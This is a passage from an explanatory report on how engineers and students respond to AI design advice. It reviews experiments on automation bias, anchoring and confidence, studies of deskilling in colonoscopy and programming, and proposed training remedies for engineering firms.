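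The effect disappeared with three objectives, perhaps because two objectives gave people too little to decide on, whereas with three many of them ranked the objectives and worked down the list. But the second experiment also used different brackets and different people, who knew slightly more about optimisation. When the researchers counted near-ties as ties, the effect in the first experiment shrank but remained, while the result with three objectives depended on the threshold. The evidence that arbitrary advice can sway a choice is therefore stronger than the evidence that a third objective prevents it.

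The scoring also penalised some good engineering. It gave every objective equal weight, but several participants put strength first because the bracket would carry an aircraft engine. A participant who rejected a lighter bracket for that reason could be counted as ignoring correct advice.

### Truss experiments from 2021 and 2022

Two earlier projects used trusses, which are frames of straight bars like those in many railway bridges. Both predate the generative AI that designers use now.

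In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave some teams help from a deep-learning system and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. The AI improved the results of low-performing teams before the change, but it hurt high-performing teams both before and after it. According to the paper's highlights, the AI also reduced the mental demand on designers in the high-performing teams and gave them an "illusion of success".

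These designers apparently thought less and did worse, but felt that things were going well. A later summary from the same research programme, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, instead attributes the strong teams' trouble partly to "cognitive overload". The two explanations conflict, and the paper's own highlights are the better guide to what it measured.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Nandy and colleagues note that AI does not always hold capable designers back, citing a 2022 study in which Song and colleagues found that individuals designing drones produced better designs with AI help, whether or not they considered themselves experts. The illusion of success also appears outside engineering. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with about 500 participants, who did better with ChatGPT,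 unlike Zhang's strong teams with AI, but overestimated how well they had done.

Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed an experiment with 100 mechanical engineering students. Each student saw an unfinished truss and chose the change they thought would most improve its strength-to-weight ratio. The AI then suggested a change, which the student could accept or reject in favour of any other move. Students immediately learned whether their final move had helped, and gained or lost five points accordingly. They also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves. For the first 20 problems, the AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the other half. The two accuracies were later swapped, but this analysis covers only the problems before the swap.

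The students found the task hard. Without help, they averaged −36 and −34 on a scale from −100 to 100, which means that only about a third of their moves were good. They would have gained by accepting nearly all of the accurate AI's suggestions and very few of the inaccurate one's. With the inaccurate AI, less confident students tended to accept more suggestions, and they finished with lower scores. With the accurate AI, self-confidence was not clearly related to acceptance or scores. Chong and colleagues also found that students' confidence mostly did not match their ability when the AI was poor, so the students who relied on it were not reliably the ones who needed help.

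Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that, in a companion study of chess, poor AI advice lowered players' self-confidence, which drove their decisions to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. The chess study is the main source of the result this research is often remembered for, that people blame themselves for an AI's mistakes and then depend on it more. In the truss experiment, the AI's accuracy had no effect on self-confidence at first, but self-confidence fell when the accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved.

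Nandy and colleagues report that, from one truss problem to the next, lower self-confidence went with less acceptance of advice, whereas in chess it went with more. Chong and colleagues point out that their chess analysis compares people's overall habits, not their successive decisions. A generally unsure student could accept many suggestions and still become warier after a bad move. Self-blame is a plausible reason for designers to keep following a poor adviser, but the evidence for it comes from chess.

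### How a single decision goes wrong

The simplest reason designers follow wrong advice is that checking it takes effort. Suppose an engineer needs a minute to read the software's girder proposal and half an hour to check it. If the last fifty proposals were sound, the full check seems unnecessary, so she shortens it and eventually skips it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer.

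People may be more tempted to accept AI advice without checking it when the AI is better. In discussing Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, the HBS AI Institute quotes his warning that people may end up "falling asleep at the wheel" if the AI seems too good. His reasoning applies to engineers too, because it does not depend on what people are checking. Putting in less effort could also explain why the strong truss teams did worse with AI, since they found the work less demanding.

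People may also take on the AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people online to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, compared with 64% for people on their own, and its stated confidence averaged about 80%.

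During the second stage, participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, but their own predictions did not improve. This left most of them more overconfident, because 201 of the 270 were already overconfident in that stage but less confident than the AI. At the start, more accurate participants had been slightly more confident than others, but this link disappeared once the AI was involved. Participants who got no feedback on whether they were right kept much of the added confidence after the AI was removed. With immediate feedback, the effect was weaker and not clearly detectable in the last stage.

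Confidence picked up from the AI did not make people more likely to follow its advice. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy rejected its correct advice more often and followed its wrong advice less often. Li and colleagues attribute this to people sticking to their own answers once they had become more confident. The task was very different from structural design, but designers get even less feedback than the participants did, because nobody tells an engineer within seconds that a girder is wrong.

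Misplaced self-blame instead increases reliance on the AI by lowering people's confidence. A person accepts a poor move suggested by the AI and gets a bad result. Because the feedback applies to the joint decision, she concludes that she is playing badly. She is then less sure of her own next move and takes the AI's suggestion again. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence, again from outside engineering, that less confident people are more likely to accept an AI's suggestion. Its 121 participants predicted whether share prices would rise or fall, and then saw an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 42% of the time if they had been unsure and 23% of the time if they had been confident.

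The confident participants also paid more attention to the AI's stated accuracy. They switched 16% of the time when it was 51%, and 30% of the time when it was 80%. Unsure participants switched 40% and 45% of the time, which is not a statistically clear difference. If graduate engineers behave the same way, a warning that the software is often wrong may have the least effect on those who are unsure, though they need it most.

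Anchoring means that a person's final answer stays close to the first one she saw. An engineer who would have arrived at a flange 40 millimetres thick might see the software's 25 and change it to 30. She has rejected the advice, so her mistake would not appear in a count of accepted errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) looked for both anchoring and automation bias in pathology. AI improved performance overall, but about 7% of the time it led people into an error they would otherwise have avoided, which is automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it brought people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

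Seeing AI advice before or after forming an answer can make people more or less likely to follow it. In the bracket experiments, participants saw the AI's suggestion alongside the designs. In the truss and income experiments, they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This keeps the AI's number from influencing their first answer, but it may also anchor them to that answer, which could explain why they rejected some good advice. Cognitive forcing deliberately uses the same order as a safeguard.

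### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

An experiment suggests that engineering students do not trust large language models too much, although people are usually thought to trust automation too much. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four solutions, two right and two wrong, that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had written to problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. The students judged whether each solution was correct, without using AI themselves.

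| Experiment | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nandy and colleagues, two objectives | 17% | 27% |
| Nandy and colleagues, three objectives | 33% | 24% |
| Nandy and colleagues, three objectives and an example | 17% | 27% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 7.9% | 21.1% |

The bracket figures are medians, and each person saw only six wrong suggestions, so the difference between 17% and 33% is one bracket. Deutsch and Oca's 7.9% is six acceptances out of 76. The students who used AI the most judged the solutions less accurately, but four questions are too few to measure any one student's accuracy well, and the correlation does not show whether using AI caused the mistakes.

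Other experiments found far more over-reliance. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that participants in research at Wharton accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that research used puzzles that prompt a quick, wrong answer unless people stop to reason. The engineering students, by contrast, had studied the subject, and in the bracket task they could also see the mass and displacement.

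The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, fits this explanation. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. In five of the nine, paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their real jobs. But non-experts can also have low rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates below 10% both in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and in the general public.

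Expertise does not fully protect people from following wrong advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that, in healthcare tests, experts often struggle to recognise and recover from an AI's mistakes. The engineering experiments may also understate over-reliance.

The advisers in these studies were wrong often enough to make suspicion reasonable: in 29% of the bracket decisions that had a better answer and in half of Deutsch and Oca's solutions. Nandy and colleagues cite earlier work in which trust in an automated system declined only when its accuracy fell to 70%, so their adviser may have been just inaccurate enough to lose people's trust. A commercial program that sized 199 out of 200 girders correctly would give engineers much less reason to look for the wrong one. The same engineers could go from rejecting too much advice to accepting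 too much because the software had improved.

The experiments also test only whether people accept bad suggestions. The Sleipner engineers went wrong by assuming that anything their program didn't flag was safe. None of the bracket, truss or problem-solving experiments tests for that mistake, for example by giving people a list of critical places with one missing. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges this gap in its own design.

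The two kinds of error also differ in severity. An engineer who rejects a sound girder may lose an afternoon or use more steel than necessary, while one who accepts an unsound girder may endanger people. An experiment that scores both as one wrong answer can make a cautious engineer look like a poor user of AI.

### What students, short tasks and simulated advisers can show

Engineering students are closer to practising engineers than most participants in experiments on reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 such experiments, 20 of which used lay people or online workers. But students have not spent years seeing which designs cause problems on site, and they do not sign drawings.

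More advanced students seem to check more. In *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering*, Swenty, Dymond and colleagues (2026) had 194 students on structural courses solve homework problems by hand and then, about a week later, solve the same ones using only AI. More students got the right answer with AI than by hand on 75% of the questions, although the AI handled diagrams poorly. Fourth-year students often checked the output by hand or with engineering judgement, while second-year students were less able to. However, only 22 participants were on the fourth-year course, and everyone had seen the problems before using AI. If the trend continues into practice, experienced engineers will catch more errors than students, provided their employers give them time to check.

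Nandy and colleagues paid participants for about half an hour, which left at most a minute for each pair of brackets. A bridge designer usually has far longer, though perhaps not when other jobs are waiting. Short sessions also don't show what happens as people get used to a system. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies of corporate credit rating in which people made estimates before seeing the AI's. Over three sessions, these first estimates grew closer to the AI's suggestions, and accuracy improved. The participants may have learned from the AI. But an engineer whose first estimate always resembles the software's is a weaker independent check on it, even without any lasting loss of skill.

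A simulated adviser lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong, which would be hard with a commercial product. However, the simulated errors are crude. The bracket adviser recommended the wrong bracket, while real advice can be mostly sound but leave something out. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026) describes AI advice on wiring a home heat pump that was plausible but omitted key requirements of the US National Electrical Code. The designer found the omissions through repeated questioning. This is only one case, and a designer who had missed the omissions could not have reported them.

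Many design tools also depend on what the engineer enters. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023), designers used software that generates light, strong parts from the loads and limits they specify. Many designers specified the loads wrongly, and only one of the engineering participants produced a part that met both the shape and the structural requirements to their own satisfaction, although the type of task was familiar. If an engineer enters half the real load and accepts the result, the design may be correct for the load entered and the part may still break, yet researchers who score designers on following correct advice would count this as a success.

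How software presents its designs also affects people's choices. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to choose the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drones. The students chose most accurately when they saw only performance figures. Adding a picture made them less accurate, as did a longer list, and they favoured conventional, symmetrical shapes. Xu and colleagues judged the choices by simulated performance, so students got no credit for spotting something in a picture that the simulation had missed, such as a bolt that no spanner could reach.

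It is therefore unsafe to apply any of these percentages to a design office. The experiments are better evidence of when advice sways people. In the bracket data, choices varied more between pairs of designs than between people. The same engineer might overrule the software on a girder she understands and defer to it on the next one, so a firm that wants to know its own error rate would have to measure it decision by decision.

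## Does relying on AI weaken engineers' skills, or stop juniors from gaining them?

The experiments on AI advice tested single decisions, not whether months of work with AI change what an engineer can do alone. No published study appears to have measured skill loss in practising civil or structural engineers, so the evidence has to come from doctors, pilots, accountants, programmers and students.

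Deskilling and failure to acquire skill require different tests. To test for deskilling, a researcher can assess experienced people before they start using AI and again later without it. Newcomers have no earlier skill to compare with, so the researcher has to compare them with similar newcomers who learned without AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls failure to acquire skill the more awkward problem because it affects newcomers, whom companies are already hiring in smaller numbers.

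### Which skills fade first

People lose skills they stop using, but some parts of a skill last longer than others. An engineer who sized girders by hand for ten years and has let software do it for the last five will still know what a bending moment is. But she may have lost the habit of estimating the answer before she looks at the screen, and she may no longer notice a wrong figure.

The best evidence on which skills fade first comes from aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues as finding that automation leaves manual skills largely intact, but that people get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wander more. This qualifies Bainbridge's point that physical skills decline without use. If the pattern carries over, it is bad news for structural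 engineers, whose judgement consists almost entirely of diagnosing and deciding. A bridge inspector might still be able to tap concrete properly but get worse at working out what a hollow sound means.

Accountants are a closer match to engineers at a desk. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, published a study in 2018 of a group who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

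According to Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, one irony of automation is that, when it is efficient and reliable, it can hide an operator's weak performance and give a false sense of security. They mention a flight crew that relied on automated settings and did not realise the plane was 70 miles off course.

Engineers can recover a faded skill if they have time to practise, as the Sleipner designers did when they returned to slide-rule methods.

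### The colonoscopy study and its critics

The most discussed evidence of deskilling through AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The task resembles searching a bridge for cracks with software that marks them, so it is a better comparison for inspection than for design.

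In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

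Scientific American reports that each of these doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and that they had the AI on some days but not others. The study therefore measured how they worked without a tool they were still using on other days. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who use such tools continuously become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they make decisions without them. That would be a loss of effort or attention more than of knowledge. A doctor who has stopped searching the corners of the screen may still be able to recognise an adenoma there.

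One critic, a doctor, told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more through chance in such a small dataset. The arithmetic supports him for individual doctors. The 19 doctors averaged about 34 of the 648 examinations each, and a rate measured on 34 patients typically varies by nearly 8 percentage points. Chance is a weaker explanation for the combined result, because a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if nothing had really changed and the examinations were independent.

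A more serious published criticism, listed by Margondai and colleagues, is that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

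Two secondary measures, the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths, also did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It is evidence against a large loss, but advanced growths are less common, so a study of this size could miss a modest decline in their detection.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), looked for the effect by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six doctors who had already done more than 1,000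 colonoscopies, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling from AI may be temporary and disappear some time after people stop using it. That would make the two results compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss, because its estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the six doctors also had a higher rate at the end than at the start and three had a lower one, which the averages do not show.

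Lost attention and lost ability call for different remedies from an engineering firm. Suppose a bridge inspector uses crack-marking software on nine bridges and then inspects the tenth without it. If the software has only made her look less carefully, the firm can warn her, give her more time or schedule several unaided inspections in a row. If she can no longer tell a harmless surface crack from a structural one, she needs retraining. The colonoscopy studies fit lost attention somewhat better, but neither tested the doctors' knowledge separately from their performance.

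### Learning something new with an AI assistant

The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors. They found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, symptoms and other factors, the last figure was barely higher than the first. The doctors performed better with the software, but their unaided detection did not clearly improve, even with more than a year of additional practice. Some did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit.

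*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested learning more directly, in a randomised trial of 52 programmers run for the AI company Anthropic. All of them wrote Python code at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, which would supply complete, correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

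Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for those who had AI and 67% for those who did not. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is substantial for about half an hour's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. People without AI had run into more errors as they worked and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished. An engineer checking a girder designed by AI needs much the same skill as a programmer debugging code, because both have to notice that something is wrong and trace it to a cause.

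Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Trio was new to all of them, so they were more like a steel designer taking on a first timber bridge than a new graduate. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, which suggests that experience doesn't protect people from learning less when they use AI for unfamiliar work.

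How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
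| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of those who had no AI. Asking questions was therefore associated with avoiding the loss, but not with learning much more than people who worked without AI. The groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may simply be better learners. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the six patterns.

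The trial lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterwards. They earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could. Graduates in a busy design office may also feel pressed for time, but they stay for years and can go back to what they didn't understand. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that carry out whole tasks to reduce learning further, because writing a question for a chatbot at least makes people think about the problem.

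Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate results but made people worse at later tasks without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. There too, people who used the assistant to explain concepts did best, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

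AI users probably learn less partly because they spend less time on each task. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students worked without AI and 29 with it. On one task, those without AI took 11.4 minutes on average and those with it took 5.9. Two days later, 65% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 45% of the AI users. Perhaps the students without AI remembered more because they had spent longer on the work. If so, a firm that uses AI to halve the time a graduate spends on each girder also halves the graduate's practice, unless the graduate works through twice as many girders.

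Managers may not notice a difference in skill, because they see the work people do with the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three stages, with optional AI help only in the second. In the last stage, those who had used the help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, and their speed with the AI overstated what they could do alone. These participants also chose whether to ask for help, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

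Weak skills can lead engineers to rely on AI, and that reliance can weaken their skills further. Senior software students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) said they handed decisions to AI because they felt unprepared, and then relied on it more as a result. Some later took the decisions back, drawing on their own knowledge and experience. A graduate engineer who never had the chance to build that knowledge would find this harder.

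### How engineering students check AI answers

Two studies from 2026 are closer to structural work, although neither measured whether AI changed what students could do without it. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 105 students at Boston University at the start and end of a course on forces in beams, frames and trusses. Students could use AI for homework and a truss design project but not in exams.

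The share of students who had never used AI for mechanics fell from 33% to 6% over the semester. Much of the class did something like an independent check of the AI's answers. At the start, 25 of 100 students said they solved the problem again themselves, and 30 of 99 did at the end. The number who said they only read through the AI's steps fell from 34 to 26, but the number who checked little, or only under some conditions, rose from 5 to 12.

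The students reported their own habits, and Geng and colleagues used AI models to sort the written answers without a human-coded sample for comparison. Stronger students used AI less at first. In the top quarter of midterm results, 10 of 24 students had never used it for mechanics, compared with 3 of 22 in the bottom quarter. Geng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether heavy use displaced practice that students needed or struggling students went to AI for help.

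In *Student Successes and Struggles when Adopting Text-based AI Activities*, Solnosky (2026) built AI into assignments in two steel design courses at Pennsylvania State University, one for future structural engineers and one for students of other building disciplines. In one assignment, students had to fix a faulty floor design while meeting several technical constraints. Both groups trusted the AI's results more than a professional engineer should. The future structural engineers often reported that working by hand would have been faster.

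Students who can do a calculation by hand can choose whether to use the AI, and can notice when it is wasting their time. Surprisingly, though, the students from other disciplines often did better on the assignments. Only 19 of those 60 students took part in the study, compared with nearly all of the structural students, so they may have been the most motivated. The two courses also expected different levels of mastery.

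### What routine work teaches

Engineers who worry about their profession's future make a broader argument than any of these experiments can test. *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?* (Rustell, 2026) begins with an engineer reviewing an AI's design for a retaining wall, which holds back soil. The calculations are right and the code checks pass, but the ground in the site photographs worries her. She remembers a similar site where an unrecorded service trench had changed the drainage. She asks for more boreholes, and they reveal a perched water table, which is water trapped in the ground above the normal water level.

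A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The sideways push of dry soil on each metre of wall is ½KγH², where γ is the soil's weight per cubic metre, H is the height of the wall, and K is the fraction of the vertical pressure that acts sideways, about a third for gravel. For 4 metres of gravel weighing 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, the push is ½ × ⅓ × 18 × 4², or 48 kilonewtons. If trapped water fills the gravel to the top, the water alone pushes with ½ × 10 × 4², or 80 kilonewtons, and the gravel, now partly buoyant, adds about 27. The total of 107 kilonewtons is more than twice the load that a program would calculate, with correct arithmetic, if it assumed the gravel was dry.

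Rustell uses the engineer as an illustration, and his argument rests mainly on how she gained her instinct. Engineers learn judgement by checking calculations, reviewing drawings and writing specifications while someone experienced explains what to do and why. An engineer who has worked through several walls by hand knows that water is usually the input to worry about. Rustell thinks that one who has never checked a wall manually will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI's version. He runs an AI company, Inframatic, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

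Prevatt, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Florida, argues in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (2026) that engineers develop judgement by staying with a problem from the first design through construction and into use, and seeing what happens when site conditions depart from their assumptions. When a firm splits the work into small tasks and shares them among software, contractors and juniors, nobody follows a problem for long enough to learn from it. The firm still produces drawings, calculations and reports, and its results may look adequate for years while its engineers understand less and less.

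That last step makes the argument hard to test, because every sound project is consistent with it. The argument is still plausible, since safety margins would hide a slow loss of judgement just as they hide design errors. The programming trial also supports the claim that people learn from struggling with errors. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI has already taken over much of the routine work. *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?*, a paper on engineering education, states that automation is rapidly eroding apprenticeship by eliminating entry-level learning opportunities. But the 2026 surveys found few construction organisations using AI routinely.

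Prevatt's example also fits his case imperfectly. After a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers worked out practical ways to make houses more resistant to extreme winds. Most of that knowledge never reached the model building codes or ordinary practice, and builders still put up vulnerable houses. This does show a profession failing to learn from repeated damage. But the researchers had the knowledge, so the failure seems to be that the codes and the building industry mostly didn't adopt it, and that began decades before AI. Prevatt does say that AI continues a long move towards compliance and divided tasks. If engineers' judgement declines, it will be hard to tell how much is due to AI.

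### Slide rules, spare time and tutors

Engineers have faced similar worries before, and structures did not start falling down when they gave up slide rules and drawing boards. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, accepts much of this argument but qualifies it. A slide rule does not show where the decimal point goes, so its users had to estimate the size of the answer themselves, which gave them constant practice at catching slipped decimal points. Calculators removed the need to estimate, and teachers feared that the habit would disappear.

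Calculators mostly did not weaken students' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved them. Engelhardt concludes more narrowly from this research that calculators do no harm, and often help, when teachers deliberately maintain the underlying number sense. Each new tool removes some practice that people used to get without trying, so somebody has to restore it deliberately. The shift from slide rules to calculators is therefore less reassuring than it first appears for a firm that has bought AI without changing how it trains graduates.

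The missing practice also matters more with AI than with a calculator. Millions of people use the same calculator functions and would have found a systematic mistake. An AI-written analysis of a particular bridge is new every time, as Engelhardt points out, so the engineer who receives it has to do all the checking. A generative system may also choose the loads and supports, whereas a calculator leaves the user to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues see this as a reason AI might damage skills when earlier tools did not, but they stress that the support for it so far is early and limited.

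Rustell also argues, more hopefully, that AI frees engineers for harder problems. Engineers spend hours searching old reports, cross-referencing standards and checking calculations for consistency, and he believes that handing over this work leaves them more room for judgement. But checking calculations is also on his list of tasks that teach judgement, so there is some tension between the two claims. Both can still hold for different people, because a senior engineer who has checked a thousand calculations learns little from the next one, while a graduate may learn a good deal from the tenth. No one seems to have measured how engineering firms use the time AI saves.

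AI might even do the teaching. Geng and colleagues summarise two randomised trials. In one, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better while practising but worse in a later exam without it, and a version that acted as a tutor largely removed the harm. In the other, a purpose-built AI tutor roughly doubled learning gains in a university physics course. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial with 54 participants learning to program, a structured practice environment produced larger gains than an ordinary chatbot using the same underlying model. All the participants had AI, so the trial cannot show whether the structured environment was better than learning without AI.

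Tutors of this kind work only if people use them. Engelhardt gave about fifteen students a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers. He reported informally that it was excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who just wanted the answer, because they could easily switch to an ordinary chatbot. Graduates in a design office have a stronger excuse for avoiding such a tutor, because their employer is paying for a finished girder design and their software is made to produce one.

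### Training remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Changing the AI so that it gives hints or asks questions is the only remedy here supported by randomised trials, which took place in schools and universities. Most remedies proposed for practising engineers are untested. Mori, from the colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

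Rustell suggests that graduates do a manual check before they see the AI's answer. For a girder, a graduate could spend five minutes sketching the supports, estimating the load, working out wL²/8 and writing the figure down. The graduate can then compare this figure with the software's result and ask a senior colleague about any large difference. Engelhardt teaches in a similar order. His students first build a simple simulation of about fifteen lines and watch it fail when they choose the wrong settings, and only later direct an AI to build a bigger one. He says the central untested assumption of his approach is that a brief period of manual work is enough. The truss experiments used the same order, but they measured the quality of choices, not learning. Whether this order makes reviews safer, as well as more instructive, depends partly on how firms design their review software.

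Rustell also proposes that juniors explain why an AI's output is right, not just confirm that it is. The programmers who asked questions about their code give this some indirect support. A written explanation is weak evidence of understanding, though, because the AI can write that too. Engelhardt has students defend their AI-assisted code aloud after software has removed its explanatory comments. A firm could do the same at a design review by asking a graduate what would happen to the girder if one bearing settled by 20 millimetres. The bending moment would hardly change in a single-span girder that rests freely on two supports, but it could change a lot in one that runs continuously over several.

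Planted errors train people to find faults. Engelhardt gives students a subtly wrong simulation, perhaps with a force acting in the wrong direction, and marks them on the diagnosis. He has set such quizzes for years but reports no comparison with students who did not take them. An exercise for structural engineers could use a model that wrongly clamps the girder's ends or treats a blockwork wall as concrete, mixed in with sound designs so that nobody knows which one is faulty. AI users in the Shen and Tamkin trial fell furthest behind in debugging, so the exercise at least targets the skill most at risk. However, engineers who expect a planted error will look harder than they do in their normal work, so good results in the exercise might not carry over.

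One remedy that follows from Prevatt's argument is time on site. A graduate who designed a retaining wall would go to see the excavation, find out where the water was, and return after a wet winter. Apprentices in the trades learn in a similar way. This is probably the slowest remedy to test, because the most instructive consequences may take decades to appear. It also takes up chargeable hours, and the graduate may have changed jobs before any cracks appear in the wall.

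Teaching people to use AI well takes fewer resources, but the results are modest so far. In one section of the Boston course, Geng and colleagues gave nine short demonstrations of how to question and test AI tools. Of 60 students who attended at least one, 25 said the demonstrations had changed how they used AI at least somewhat, and 21 reported no change. Comparing grades between sections would not show whether the demonstrations worked, because the sections had different instructors and students chose which section to take.

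Regular practice without AI is the most direct way to counter deskilling, but nobody knows how much an engineer needs, or whether an hour a month would be enough to maintain a habit such as estimating. It is also hard to enforce. In the first pilot for the Anthropic trial, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another group of participants and used screen recordings to check that they complied. Engelhardt holds his AI-free quizzes in class for a similar reason.

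An engineering firm could test its engineers each year on comparable problems from old projects, giving them only paper and a calculator. By keeping the results, it could see whether its engineers were getting worse at working without AI, and whether graduates who joined after the firm adopted it ever caught up with those who joined before.

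## What happens to the skill and discretion of trades workers and machine operators?

Carpenters, bricklayers and excavator operators also learn judgement from routine work, and they write down even less of it than engineers do. The debate over how machines affect this kind of skill began long before AI, and much of it goes back to one book.

### Braverman and his critics

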